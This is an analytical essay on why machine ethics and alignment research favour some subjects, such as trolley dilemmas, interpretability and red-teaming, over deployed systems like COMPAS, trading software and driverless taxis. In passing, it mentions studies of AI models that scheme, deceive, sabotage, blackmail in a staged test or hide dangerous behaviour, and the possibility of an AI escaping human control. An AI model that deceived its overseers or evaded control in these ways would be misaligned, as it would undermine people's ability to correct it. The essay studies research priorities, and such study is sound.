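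COMPAS, a program that American courts use, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. A judge makes the decision, so COMPAS isn't quite a deployed agent. In May 2016 ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Among those who were not charged with a new crime over the next two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

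ProPublica could not examine the secret formula behind COMPAS, but it obtained the scores through a public records request and then released its data. Fairness researchers used the data heavily, and COMPAS became one of the best-known examples of a biased algorithm. The article opened with individual cases in which the software had given a high risk rating to a black 18-year-old who took a child's bicycle and scooter, and a low one to a white man with convictions for armed robbery. Criminologists had been studying risk scores for decades, but newcomers still took up the subject. Machine ethicists did not take it up as fairness researchers did, and courts are also missing from the applications in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey.

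*Flash Boys*, by the journalist Michael Lewis, did something similar for trading software in March 2014. Its hero is Brad Katsuyama, a trader at the Royal Bank of Canada who noticed that shares on offer disappeared whenever he tried to buy them. His order reached some exchanges a fraction of a second before others, so fast traders could see the first purchase and raise their prices at the remaining exchanges before the rest of the order arrived. Katsuyama's team first delayed parts of each order so that they arrived together, then founded a market that slows every order by 350 millionths of a second by sending it through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre.

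Lewis said on television that the stock market was "rigged", and his book became a bestseller. The public now had a simple story about trading software, with a hero and villains, although the victims were still savers who each lost very little. The publicity apparently did not bring machine ethicists to the subject. In a survey published six years later, Tolmeijer and colleagues found no ethical machine for finance.

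### Comparing the predictions with what happened

The table gives the actual level of attention for each case, followed by what each explanation predicts.

| | Driverless trains | Autonomous weapons | COMPAS | Trading after *Flash Boys* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual public debate | Little | Much | Much | Much |
| Actual work by machine ethicists | Little | Much | Little | Little |
| Ready-made puzzle | Much | Much | Little | Little |
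| Identifiable deaths | Much | Much | Little | Little |
| Cheap data | Much | Unclear: surveys are easy, software is secret | Much, once ProPublica released its data | Little |
| Existing experts | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| One moral choice | Little | Much | Unclear: each score is for one person, but the bias appears only across thousands | Little |
| Press, funders and companies | Little | Much | Much | Much |

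The existing-experts explanation predicts that machine ethicists would pay little attention to any of the four subjects. It is right about three, but so is anyone who always predicts neglect. It is wrong about weapons, the only one of the four that could count against it. Together with cars and medicine, weapons make it a poor explanation of what machine ethicists chose to study, though it may still explain why particular people stayed away from finance.

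The ready-made puzzle explanation also fits three cases but fails on trains. That failure is fairly easy to understand, because a train with no choice of track only appears to fit the trolley problem. Machine ethicists may have wanted both an established body of moral argument and a machine with a choice to make. Cars, weapons and the medical problem that the Andersons programmed all have both. This combination does best of the six explanations on the machine ethicists' side, but two explanations together can fit a handful of cases more easily than one can, especially when the outcomes are already known.

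The explanation based on identifiable deaths has the same record in the table but less supporting evidence. The original experiments have mostly failed to replicate, and COMPAS and *Flash Boys* both drew wide public attention without a death. A looser version, that people respond to vivid stories, would fit all four cases, but it is hard to test because it is easy to call a subject vivid once it has become famous.

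Easy access to data is a poor explanation for which technologies researchers chose, but a better one for how they studied them. Surveys suited psychologists who were already interested in cars, and ProPublica's data helped computer scientists who were already interested in fairness.

The explanation based on publicity and money fits the public debate in every case, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because press coverage is a large part of public debate. The explanation does not fit the behaviour of machine ethicists, most of whom ignored COMPAS and *Flash Boys*. Publicity probably enlarged the work on dilemmas once it had begun, and drew in people like the users of the Moral Machine, but it was not enough to start work on a new subject.

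A reason outside these six fits the machine ethicists' choices in all four cases. Rahwan and colleagues argue for studying a technology before it spreads. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can most easily influence a technology when they know least about its effects, and by the time they know more, habits and institutions have formed around it that are hard to change. A researcher who accepts this will prefer cars and weapons still in development to trains, court scores and trading programs already in use. Bonnefon made a practical version of this argument in CNRS News, writing that governments and carmakers should know what the public finds acceptable before large numbers of self-driving cars are on the road. This reason is obviously connected to how much good the research might do, unlike a liking for old puzzles or simple choices. However, it would not justify any particular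 question about cars, and people can easily offer it afterwards for a topic they chose on other grounds.

The remaining explanations overlap a great deal. A single choice between two outcomes made the trolley problem a good puzzle, and it also fits on one survey screen and in one headline. Removing any one of these advantages might have changed little, because the others would have remained.

Four cases are too few to tell the six explanations apart. Suppose each explanation has a weight, and the attention a technology receives is the sum of the weights of the explanations that apply to it. Four cases give four equations with six unknowns, so if one set of weights fits, infinitely many others do too. Changing one "unclear" in the table to "much" would also change the results. A stronger test would use 50 or more technologies. One group would rate each technology for features such as whether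 it can kill or makes a single choice, without knowing how much had been written about it. A second group would count the papers and news stories.

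## Whether the dilemmas deserved the attention

Even if machine ethicists took up the self-driving dilemma because it was familiar and came down to a single choice, they could still have been right to study it. From about 2015, several writers argued that they were wrong, some because the dilemmas drew attention away from AI already in use, and others because the dilemmas were a poor guide even to cars.

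Crawford and Calo made the broader complaint in 2016. Their argument has four steps:

1. Imagined situations have dominated public debate about the social effects of AI.
2. Researchers lack agreed methods for assessing the lasting effects of AI already in use.
3. Imagined situations give little guidance about those effects.
4. Researchers and funders should therefore put much more work into assessing systems in use.

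Crawford and Calo gave no figures for step 1, but it fits the debate about driverless cars fairly well. In Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith recalled that the question journalists, regulators and academics had recently asked most often was whom a car should kill. An influential working group had briefly listed the trolley problem among the biggest barriers to automated driving. Step 1 fits the wider debate less well, since ethics of any kind was the main topic of only 6% of the AI articles that Chuan and colleagues sampled from US newspapers.

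Crawford and Calo also grouped superintelligence with the trolley problem, and thought people had discussed it even more. Both subjects were hypothetical in 2016, but for different reasons. Nobody had built a superintelligent machine, though AI has since become far more capable, so that worry is now less remote. Trolley cases have not become common even though driverless cars have arrived.

They had good examples for steps 2 and 3. A machine-learning model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications wrongly recommended sending people with asthma home. The hospital automatically sent these patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records as people who needed further care. An imagined choice between two patients would not have exposed this mistake, which came from how the hospital produced its records.

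Step 4 can hold even if the dilemmas have some value, and Crawford and Calo called thought experiments valuable but insufficient. But it assumes that effort can move from one kind of work to the other. A philosopher who specialises in killing and letting die may not be good at checking hospital records, though a funder can pay somebody else to do it.

### What a driverless car calculates

In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) argued that the trolley dilemma misdescribes how driverless cars make decisions. A person in a trolley case makes one choice knowing what each option will lead to, while a driverless car makes a long series of choices with incomplete information. Roff expected engineers to use a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the car estimates probabilities about its surroundings, such as a 2% chance that a person at the kerb is about to step out, and revises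 them with new sensor readings. The car then takes the action with the best expected total of rewards and penalties, giving less weight to those further in the future.

Suppose, with invented figures, that braking hard carries a penalty of 1 for delay and discomfort, hitting a pedestrian carries a penalty of 1,000, and braking always prevents the collision. If the chance that the pedestrian steps out is p, driving on has an expected penalty of 1,000p, so the car brakes whenever p is above 0.1%. Raising the penalty for hitting the pedestrian to 10,000 lowers that threshold to 0.01%. The engineers decide how much delay to accept in return for less risk to pedestrians, but they never choose a victim. Roff thinks the important moral questions are about choices like this one.

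Roff adds that it would be hard to teach a car to resolve dilemmas. Software that learns from experience needs a lot of it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, let a drone crash more than 11,500 times while it learned to navigate. An engineer would also have to specify which outcome was right, and philosophers have not agreed on that.

This describes driving well, whether or not engineers use Roff's model. But to set the penalty of 1,000, they must decide whether a passenger's death gets the same penalty as a pedestrian's, and whether killing somebody is worse than failing to prevent a death.

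Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, makes a similar point against critics who say that reasoning about risk is different in kind from reasoning about certain outcomes. In the best-known theory of decisions under risk, the car should take the action with the highest

Σ (probability of each possible situation × moral value of the action's outcome in that situation).

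Trolley cases are about the moral values, and somebody has to settle those before there is anything to multiply by the probabilities.

Keeling's reply works for the values but does not settle the formula. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) compare a one-in-two chance that one person dies with a one-in-three chance that two people die. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against 0.67) but a higher chance that somebody dies. Trolley cases can't help anyone decide which of these figures to minimise, because their outcomes are certain.

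### Cases that may never happen

Another objection is that cars will not face trolley cases. Himmelreich argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that the assumptions behind these cases conflict. On Keeling's account of the argument, a dilemma is unlikely to arise if the car is going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision, and at higher speeds the car probably won't have enough control to decide who gets hurt. Davnall reaches a similar conclusion from the physics of tyres in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019). A tyre has limited grip, and steering uses some of the grip that braking needs. Davnall argues that, because the car will know so little about the outcome, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving.

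Keeling thinks some dilemmas are plausible, such as a bus swerving into the car's lane on a narrow bridge, but mainly argues that their rarity doesn't matter. Trolley cases are meant to isolate one feature of an action and test whether it makes a moral difference. They simplify in a similar way to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, quantity and temperature. The law assumes that gas particles have no size and lose no energy when they collide. No real gas is like this, but the law still describes real gases well in many conditions.

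One of Keeling's cases shows how this could help an engineer. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A car can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and deflecting the skid. If only minimising harm matters, the car must accelerate, but Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake. Even if this situation never occurs, the case counts against a simple rule that engineers might otherwise adopt without much thought.

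The comparison with gases overstates how well moral philosophers can test their principles, though. Chemists can measure a real gas to find where the law breaks down, but philosophers rely mostly on people's judgements, some of which are odd. Joshua Greene found that most people object to pushing the heavy man off the footbridge but accept dropping him through a trapdoor by throwing a switch. It is hard to think of a moral principle that would make the trapdoor so much better.

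Keeling also gives up one popular use of the dilemmas, which was to design crash algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. An algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben compares everybody's chance of survival under each action and picks the action whose lowest chance is highest. Suppose, with invented figures, that braking gives the passenger a 90% chance and a pedestrian 20%, while swerving gives the passenger 40% and the pedestrian 60%. The lowest chance is 20% if the car brakes and 40% if it swerves, so the car swerves. A real car would have no reliable source for these percentages, and engineers increasingly train cars on examples instead of writing explicit rules. Keeling accepts this objection as decisive against such algorithms, and wants philosophers to tell engineers what matters morally instead of writing instructions for crashes.

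In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, Travis LaCroix objects to using dilemmas as benchmarks. A benchmark scores a program against a set of data. If the data are people's choices in the Moral Machine, a program gets a high score for agreeing with the majority, and researchers may then call it ethical when they have measured only that agreement. Three of the Moral Machine's creators came close to this when they helped write a proposal for a voting-based system that would settle dilemmas by aggregating people's opinions.

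LaCroix grants that survey data are the right tool for measuring what people will accept, so the complaint is about how researchers describe their results. But LaCroix goes too far in saying that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. Foot and Thomson thought several of their cases had clear answers, and were puzzled by why the answers differed between cases.

### Who is to blame

Trolley cases also usually leave out blame, an objection that Nyholm and Jilles Smids first made in 2016 and that Nyholm (2023) restates in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. A student who asks whether the person who pushes a man off a bridge would go to prison is usually told to set the question aside, but after a real crash people immediately ask who is responsible. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus in 2016, Google accepted part of the responsibility and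 promised to make its software better at predicting what buses do. Later that year, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot system died when the car failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky, and Tesla denied all responsibility.

Responsibility for a danger can also affect who should bear the risk. Nyholm cites Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, who point out that the people in trolley cases are equally innocent, whereas in traffic one person has often created the danger by being reckless. It may be fair for that person to bear more of the risk.

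Keeling replies that a trolley case can leave something out and still be relevant, because whether letting somebody die matters doesn't depend on who caused the crash. This seems right, and the Moral Machine did ask about people crossing illegally. But it also means that trolley cases can supply only part of an answer, and engineers can't use that part without the rest.

In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) argues that even if a bystander should divert the trolley in the trolley problem, a car should not swerve to avoid somebody in its path if that would put others at risk, because of how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed. This supports Nyholm's position that comparing cars with trolleys is at least indirectly useful, because the differences help identify what matters in a crash.

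That test is easy to pass, since a careful comparison with aviation or medicine would probably be useful in the same way, and possibly more so. Nyholm sensibly recommends combining trolley cases with other methods and letting different people work on each, but this doesn't settle how many people should work on trolley cases.

### Small risks over millions of trips

In an article for The Conversation, written soon after the Tempe crash, Himmelreich described joining engineers at Stanford and being surprised that they spent their meetings on how a car should approach a pedestrian crossing. The question was hard because a car moving faster than walking pace may be unable to avoid a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody wants to travel at walking pace. A car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and a little over 4 metres from 30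 km/h. A lower speed therefore prevents many of the situations in which a dilemma could arise, but makes journeys longer.

Everyday driving also raises questions of fairness. Himmelreich cites research in Portland that found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians at crossings before one stopped as passed white pedestrians, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer. A car that learned by imitating human drivers might copy this. "Algorithms become policy," as Himmelreich puts it, because the same software can run in every car, so an engineer's small decision can affect a whole country.

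Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan used the same fact to defend the dilemmas in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019). In their statistical version of the trolley problem, a car's position on the road shifts small risks from one group to another, and these risks add up over millions of trips. For example, driverless cars might overtake cyclists on narrow roads 500 million times a year (an invented figure), and each time, leaving the cyclist more room would put the car closer to oncoming traffic.

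| Room left for the cyclist | Cyclists killed per year | Passengers killed per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 1.3 m | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 1.6 m | 6 | 14 | 20 |

At 1.3 metres, the chance of a death in any one overtaking is about 1 in 28 million, so no passenger or cyclist would notice a dilemma. But the setting affects who dies. Someone who counts every death equally would choose 1.3 metres. Someone who thinks passengers should bear more of the danger, because their car creates it, might choose 1.6 metres, which saves four more cyclists and kills six more passengers. A company that wanted to protect its customers might choose 1.0 metres.

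Carmakers have considered such trade-offs. Krügel and Uhl describe a 2014 Google patent on a car's position in its lane. It covers moving away from a truck even if this brings the car closer to a smaller vehicle, and leaving more space for vulnerable road users. The patent is evidence that Google thought of the idea, but not that its cars use it.

The statistical version is the best argument for studying how cars distribute harm. It is a weaker defence of the dilemmas people studied, because those dilemmas offered different options. A car behind a cyclist can wait for a wider stretch of road, which might reduce both kinds of death, while the Moral Machine's users had to choose which of two groups would die. Nyholm quotes the philosopher Allen Wood, who makes a similar complaint about trolley cases in general and thinks the real moral issue is often how anybody allowed the situation to arise.

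Krügel and Uhl add that the results of dilemma surveys carry over to ordinary traffic only if one ignores the trade-off between how likely a collision is and how bad it would be. They tested this trade-off in a 2021 survey of 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant saw a driverless car travelling between two other vehicles and could move it to any of 99 positions. The chance of a collision was very small and was lowest in the middle, and moving the car closer to either vehicle made it more likely to hit that vehicle. Any collision would kill everybody involved.

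Most participants did more than avoid collisions, and on average they moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. When one neighbouring car had a single passenger, participants moved the driverless car about two positions further from the other car for each extra passenger in it. They gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

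Participants answered much the same way when they had to imagine sitting in the driverless car themselves, so they accepted a slightly higher risk of their own death to protect a larger group. By contrast, people in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues wanted to buy cars that protected them. In a follow-up survey, 92% of 108 participants correctly said that the middle position was safest for them, so most of the original participants had probably understood the risk.

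The sample is less representative than it looks. In an earlier version of the paper, Krügel and Uhl (2022) reported that 4,104 people took part and that they excluded more than half for failing at least one of two questions about the situation. It is also easy to accept a risk that is only imagined. Still, the survey is good evidence that people's answers about certain death are a poor guide to what they want from a car in ordinary traffic.

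### The record of real cars

Most early crashes involving self-driving cars were mundane. Nyholm counts about 20 minor ones by 2015, in which people driving ordinary cars bumped into self-driving ones. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, summarise the official investigation. The car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the collision, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never produced a reasonable plan for avoiding her. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. LaCroix adds that the software did not allow for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. When it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking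 for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. The software never weighed Herzberg's life against anyone else's, and braking would not have put anyone else in obvious danger.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi service in December 2024.

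This case comes closer to a moral trade-off. If a car stays where it is after a crash, it may block traffic and cause another collision, but moving may injure somebody underneath it. Engineers had to choose a default in advance, and pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes. But the taxi's software had failed to detect the pedestrian, so it was not sacrificing her for the sake of other drivers.

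Waymo, Google's sister company, runs a much larger taxi service. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The company has an interest in these figures, but the differences are very large. The figures are less informative about deaths. American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so even 56.7 million miles of human driving would result in only about 0.7 deaths on average.

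Waymo's cars have also made serious mistakes. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator began investigating them for driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Schools in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases, and Waymo recalled its software that December. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and the child had minor injuries. The regulator began investigating whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, which is nearly the same question Himmelreich asked about speed.

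These crashes involved failures to recognise people, unsafe defaults, broken traffic rules and possibly excessive speed, but none involved a choice between victims. Chen and colleagues also examined crash reports to the US regulator and companies' reports on tests in California, and concluded that errors of perception and classification were the main technical failures. Their review is careless in places (it dates the Tempe crash to October), but this conclusion agrees with the best-documented cases.

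The record is strong evidence that stark dilemmas are rare, but much weaker evidence about the statistical version. Nobody can tell from a single crash whether a different lane position would have saved a cyclist and killed a passenger. Investigators would need to compare many trips at different settings, which companies rarely publish.

Fear of dilemmas has not stopped Waymo's driverless taxi service from growing. By spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week, without any public agreement on whom its cars should sacrifice. This is also some evidence against the argument that such fear would keep people out of driverless cars. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* (2021) supports that argument. For one of its studies, 672 Canadian business students divided 100 points among ten technical, legal and ethical issues according to how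 risky each seemed. People who take a driverless taxi may be unusually relaxed about the technology, however, and hiring a car is different from buying one.

### Worth studying, but how much?

Trolley cases could be worth studying even if they took too large a share of the field's time. They can expose faults in a rule such as "always minimise harm", and the debate about them helped raise the question of how cars should distribute risk. That question has reached policymakers. Krügel and Uhl cite a 2020 European Commission report that recommends that driverless cars adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users and recognises that the cars continually distribute risk between people.

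This justifies some papers on the dilemmas, but not necessarily an additional one. In the rough model where one more paper is worth S/n, its value falls as the literature grows, and more than half of the papers on the ethics of driverless cars that Martinho and colleagues reviewed referred to the trolley problem. Much of what Keeling defends was already in the work of Foot, Thomson and Kamm, which did not depend on driverless cars. The critics Roff, Himmelreich, and Nyholm and Smids also added to the literature by writing about why the trolley problem deserved less attention.

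The share was therefore probably too large, though nobody has estimated S well enough to say by how much. The statistical version makes the neglect of other software harder to defend, because it treats a tiny risk on each trip as important when there are so many trips. The same reasoning applies to a fraction of a cent lost on each stock trade, or a small bias in who sees each job advertisement. A death is far worse than a lost cent, so cars might still deserve more attention. But in 2012 driverless cars were prototypes, while trading and advertising software was already making small decisions billions of times a day.

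## How alignment research divides its attention

Crawford and Calo complained in 2016 that researchers had no agreed ways to study AI already in use, but they gave no figures for how researchers spent their time. Several teams have since counted the papers. The most recent count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), covers 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or none of these. A second pass removed papers that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

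"Safety" here means work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems, so it includes most alignment research and some work on misuse. Three kinds of work make up 72% of safety research. Interpretability (761 papers) examines the inside of a model to learn how it produces its answers. Red-teaming (422 papers) means attacking a model to find inputs that make it misbehave. Alignment training (398 papers) changes how a model behaves by training it further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers.

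A researcher can do all three without ever observing a customer use the model. The evidence in the papers fits this:

| Type of evidence or method | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Inside of the model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The 0.8% is about 17 papers, and is probably a little low because the language model read only abstracts. A team that attacks a public chatbot is also testing a widely used product, though an attack shows what the product can be made to do rather than how it usually behaves.

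### How far the categories and venues produce the result

Silva's definition of ethics covers harm to people and groups, "usually in systems deployed or deployable today". Studies of harm from a program in use therefore tend to count as ethics, which partly explains the low figure for safety. But across both classes, only about 220 of 6,408 papers (3.4%) drew on deployed systems, and that total does not depend on where the line between safety and ethics falls.

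The outer limit of what counts as safety research is much less certain. An earlier count, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), used a broader definition that included robustness and all work on explaining models. Silva could match 1,882 of the papers it counted as safety. Under her rules, only 27% of these were in safety, 31% were in reliability and 32% were in none of the three subjects.

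Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, find three meanings of "alignment" in the literature: that an AI system does what its developers want, that it does not make society worse, and that it does not pursue goals that could lead it to take over. Only the second meaning is about deployed AI in realistic settings, so someone who counts papers under the third will find few field studies.

Interpretability may also rank first partly because of how Silva counts papers. Silva counts interpretability work as safety research even when it studies a toy model, provided that the paper offers general insight and treats safety as more than a side note. Whether safety was more than a side note was the least reliable judgement in the study. Two language models agreed on it for 85% of papers, but so many papers passed that they would have agreed on about 72% by chance.

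The choice of venues matters more, because Silva left out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers publish many tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, for example, has a study of whether audits before release can catch models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences, at about three months, are too slow for the field.

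Some of Silva's figures depend heavily on which venues were included. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous abilities or biological risk. If the excluded venues held another 1,000 papers on these subjects (an invented figure), the subjects' share would rise to 32%, and the share of the three largest subjects would fall from 72% to 50%. The figure for papers that drew on deployed systems would change less. It would fall to about 0.5% if none of the extra papers drew on deployed systems, and dozens of them would have to do so to raise it to even 3%.

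### Before and after release

The excluded company research might contain those papers, since companies have the records of how people use their models. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities, and added research that Anthropic and OpenAI had posted on their websites. They used a language model to classify the papers, and it labeled 1,178 as safety or reliability research. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution with a fraction of it.

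Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did much more of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to estimate how many of the testing papers dealt substantially with what happens after release. The estimates ranged from 15% to 35%, with little difference between companies and universities, but they are rough because both models left many papers unclassified.

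Their best-known result is that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers touched on high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. These are shares of all papers on generative AI (67 of 1,527 and 217 of 3,578), not of safety papers, so they aren't comparable to Silva's 0.8%. They also come from a keyword search, which may count a laboratory experiment because its abstract contains "financial" and miss a study of real chat records that contains none of the keywords.

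The same search roughly indicates how much of this work concerned the commercial subjects that machine ethicists passed over. It found about 45 papers on finance and 21 on advertising, marketing or hiring. Only 18% of the finance papers and 28% of the others counted as safety or reliability research, or about 14 papers in just over five years. The search terms did not include pricing.

### Testing the old explanations on the new field

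Ready-made methods explain a good deal of how alignment research divides its attention. Anyone with a model, a list of attacks and a program that scores the replies can write a red-teaming paper, much as anyone with an online survey could study the self-driving dilemma. But an established method is apparently not enough to keep researchers on a topic. Work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason, fell from about 18% of Silva's safety papers in 2020 (six of only 34) to 0.6% in 2025. Researchers seem to prefer methods that produce a measurable result.

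Similarly, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 125 alignment researchers were most excited about evaluations and interpretability and least excited about theory. Most did not think the field was on course to solve alignment. Berg and colleagues suspected that the favoured areas offered short-term progress that was "direct, tangible, measurable, and prestigious", but this is a guess about motives. They recruited nearly all respondents through one online forum, and they had a reason to find popular approaches overrated because their own company promotes neglected ones. A forum post, *The Field of AI Alignment*, more bluntly compares most safety researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under the streetlight, but it mostly assumes this is true.

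In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers say they have given up the goal of reverse-engineering whole models. They now choose problems that suit their skills and that they think matter for advanced AI going well. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which are experiments that stand in for the real problem. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cites the influence of work at Anthropic that looked inside a model to study whether it knew it was being tested.

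This is the clearest statement of the kind, and it isn't an admission of bias. A problem that suits a team's skills and gives clear results is more tractable, which is a good reason to work on it. The choice is selection bias only if the team would make it for the clear results even when solving the problem would do little good, and readers are unlikely to learn that from a published strategy.

Limited access to data may help explain how research attention is divided, even though companies, which have the best records of deployed AI, published slightly less on high-risk areas than universities did. Companies have reasons to keep quiet. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". The people with the data may therefore avoid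 the subject, leaving it to researchers who lack the data. One anonymous account is weak evidence, although Strauss and colleagues argue much the same from the companies' incentives. Secrecy also doesn't rule out audit studies, which should be easier to run on a chatbot than they were on Google's advertisements.

Vividness certainly influenced at least one well-known experiment. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of a staged blackmail test was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". That is a fairly sensible reason to run a demonstration, but it does not explain the conference papers. Only 14 of them are on scheming and deception, which are among the most vivid topics in the field, while 761 are on interpretability. Vividness probably affects what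 people hear about more than what most researchers work on.

### Two communities and their funders

Studies of deployed systems make up about six times as large a share of ethics papers as of safety papers, which is what one would expect if the two groups of researchers had divided the work between them. Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the groups are. They selected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, sorted authors by whether their papers used terms from a safety list or an ethics list, and linked any two authors who had written together. About 83% of the links joined people in the same group. A chain of five or fewer links connected 16.9% of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the group labels at random.

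Roytburg and Miller also stress that the connections between the groups depend on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths from one group to the other. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration arises because a few researchers write with a great many others. Half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists, though a single stray term was enough to count.

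The two fields are separate, though less so than the idea of two rival camps suggests. This separation helps explain why a safety researcher might leave deployed systems to somebody else, but it cannot explain why the two fields together produced only about 220 papers that drew on such systems.

The influence of money is harder to assess. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly known as Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from the foundation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the surge of interest in interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Two academics in the field, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, lightheartedly attributed its appeal to free pizza, students' need for advisors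 and funders' need for grant recipients.

Funders also publish lists of the research they want. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for work in 21 areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. If papers in those areas later increased while papers in similar unlisted areas did not, that would be good evidence that funding influences what researchers study. Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps they found to commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk (concern about threats to humanity's survival), but they did not test either explanation. Their figures count somewhat against the commercial one, since universities with no product to sell did only a little better. The essay *What just happened?* describes influence in the opposite direction, arguing that practical alignment work helped the leading companies build more powerful AI.

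### What experts value and what conferences publish

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) lets us compare what researchers think is valuable with what they publish. It asked specialists to rate technical areas from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, defined as how much $10 million over two years would achieve, and multiplied the two averages. Monitoring AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) scored 4.67 × 4.22 = 19.7. Testing and applying interpretability methods scored 4.38 × 4 = 17.5.

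Those scores are close, but Silva found 761 papers on interpretability and 18 on monitoring. If the value of another paper is roughly S/n and S is equal for both topics, the next paper on monitoring would be about 42 times as valuable as the next one on interpretability. That number isn't reliable, because the categories in the two studies don't match exactly, much of the work on monitoring appears outside conferences, and a product of two ratings is not S. Still, the gap in papers is so much wider than the gap in ratings that experts' views of value are unlikely to be the main reason for it.

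The survey is weak evidence for anything more precise. Of 515 researchers invited, 53 took part, and only eight or nine rated either of these two areas. Its design also limits what it could show about neglect. The list left out work on governance and on AI's social setting, and "severe harm" meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. A pricing program that cost tenants a few dollars a month would meet that threshold only if it affected an enormous number of them.

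### Harm that nobody can wait for

Some possible harms from AI are irreversible, which is a better defence of the low share of field studies than researchers' habits. After Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes, regulators learned what had gone wrong. If an AI system escaped human control for good, there might be no such investigation. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that researchers cannot ethically "test to failure" when the harm is irreversible, so they have to work from sparse and indirect evidence before the failure happens. A shortage of field studies on such harms is therefore no sign of bias, because a field study would need the harm to have occurred.

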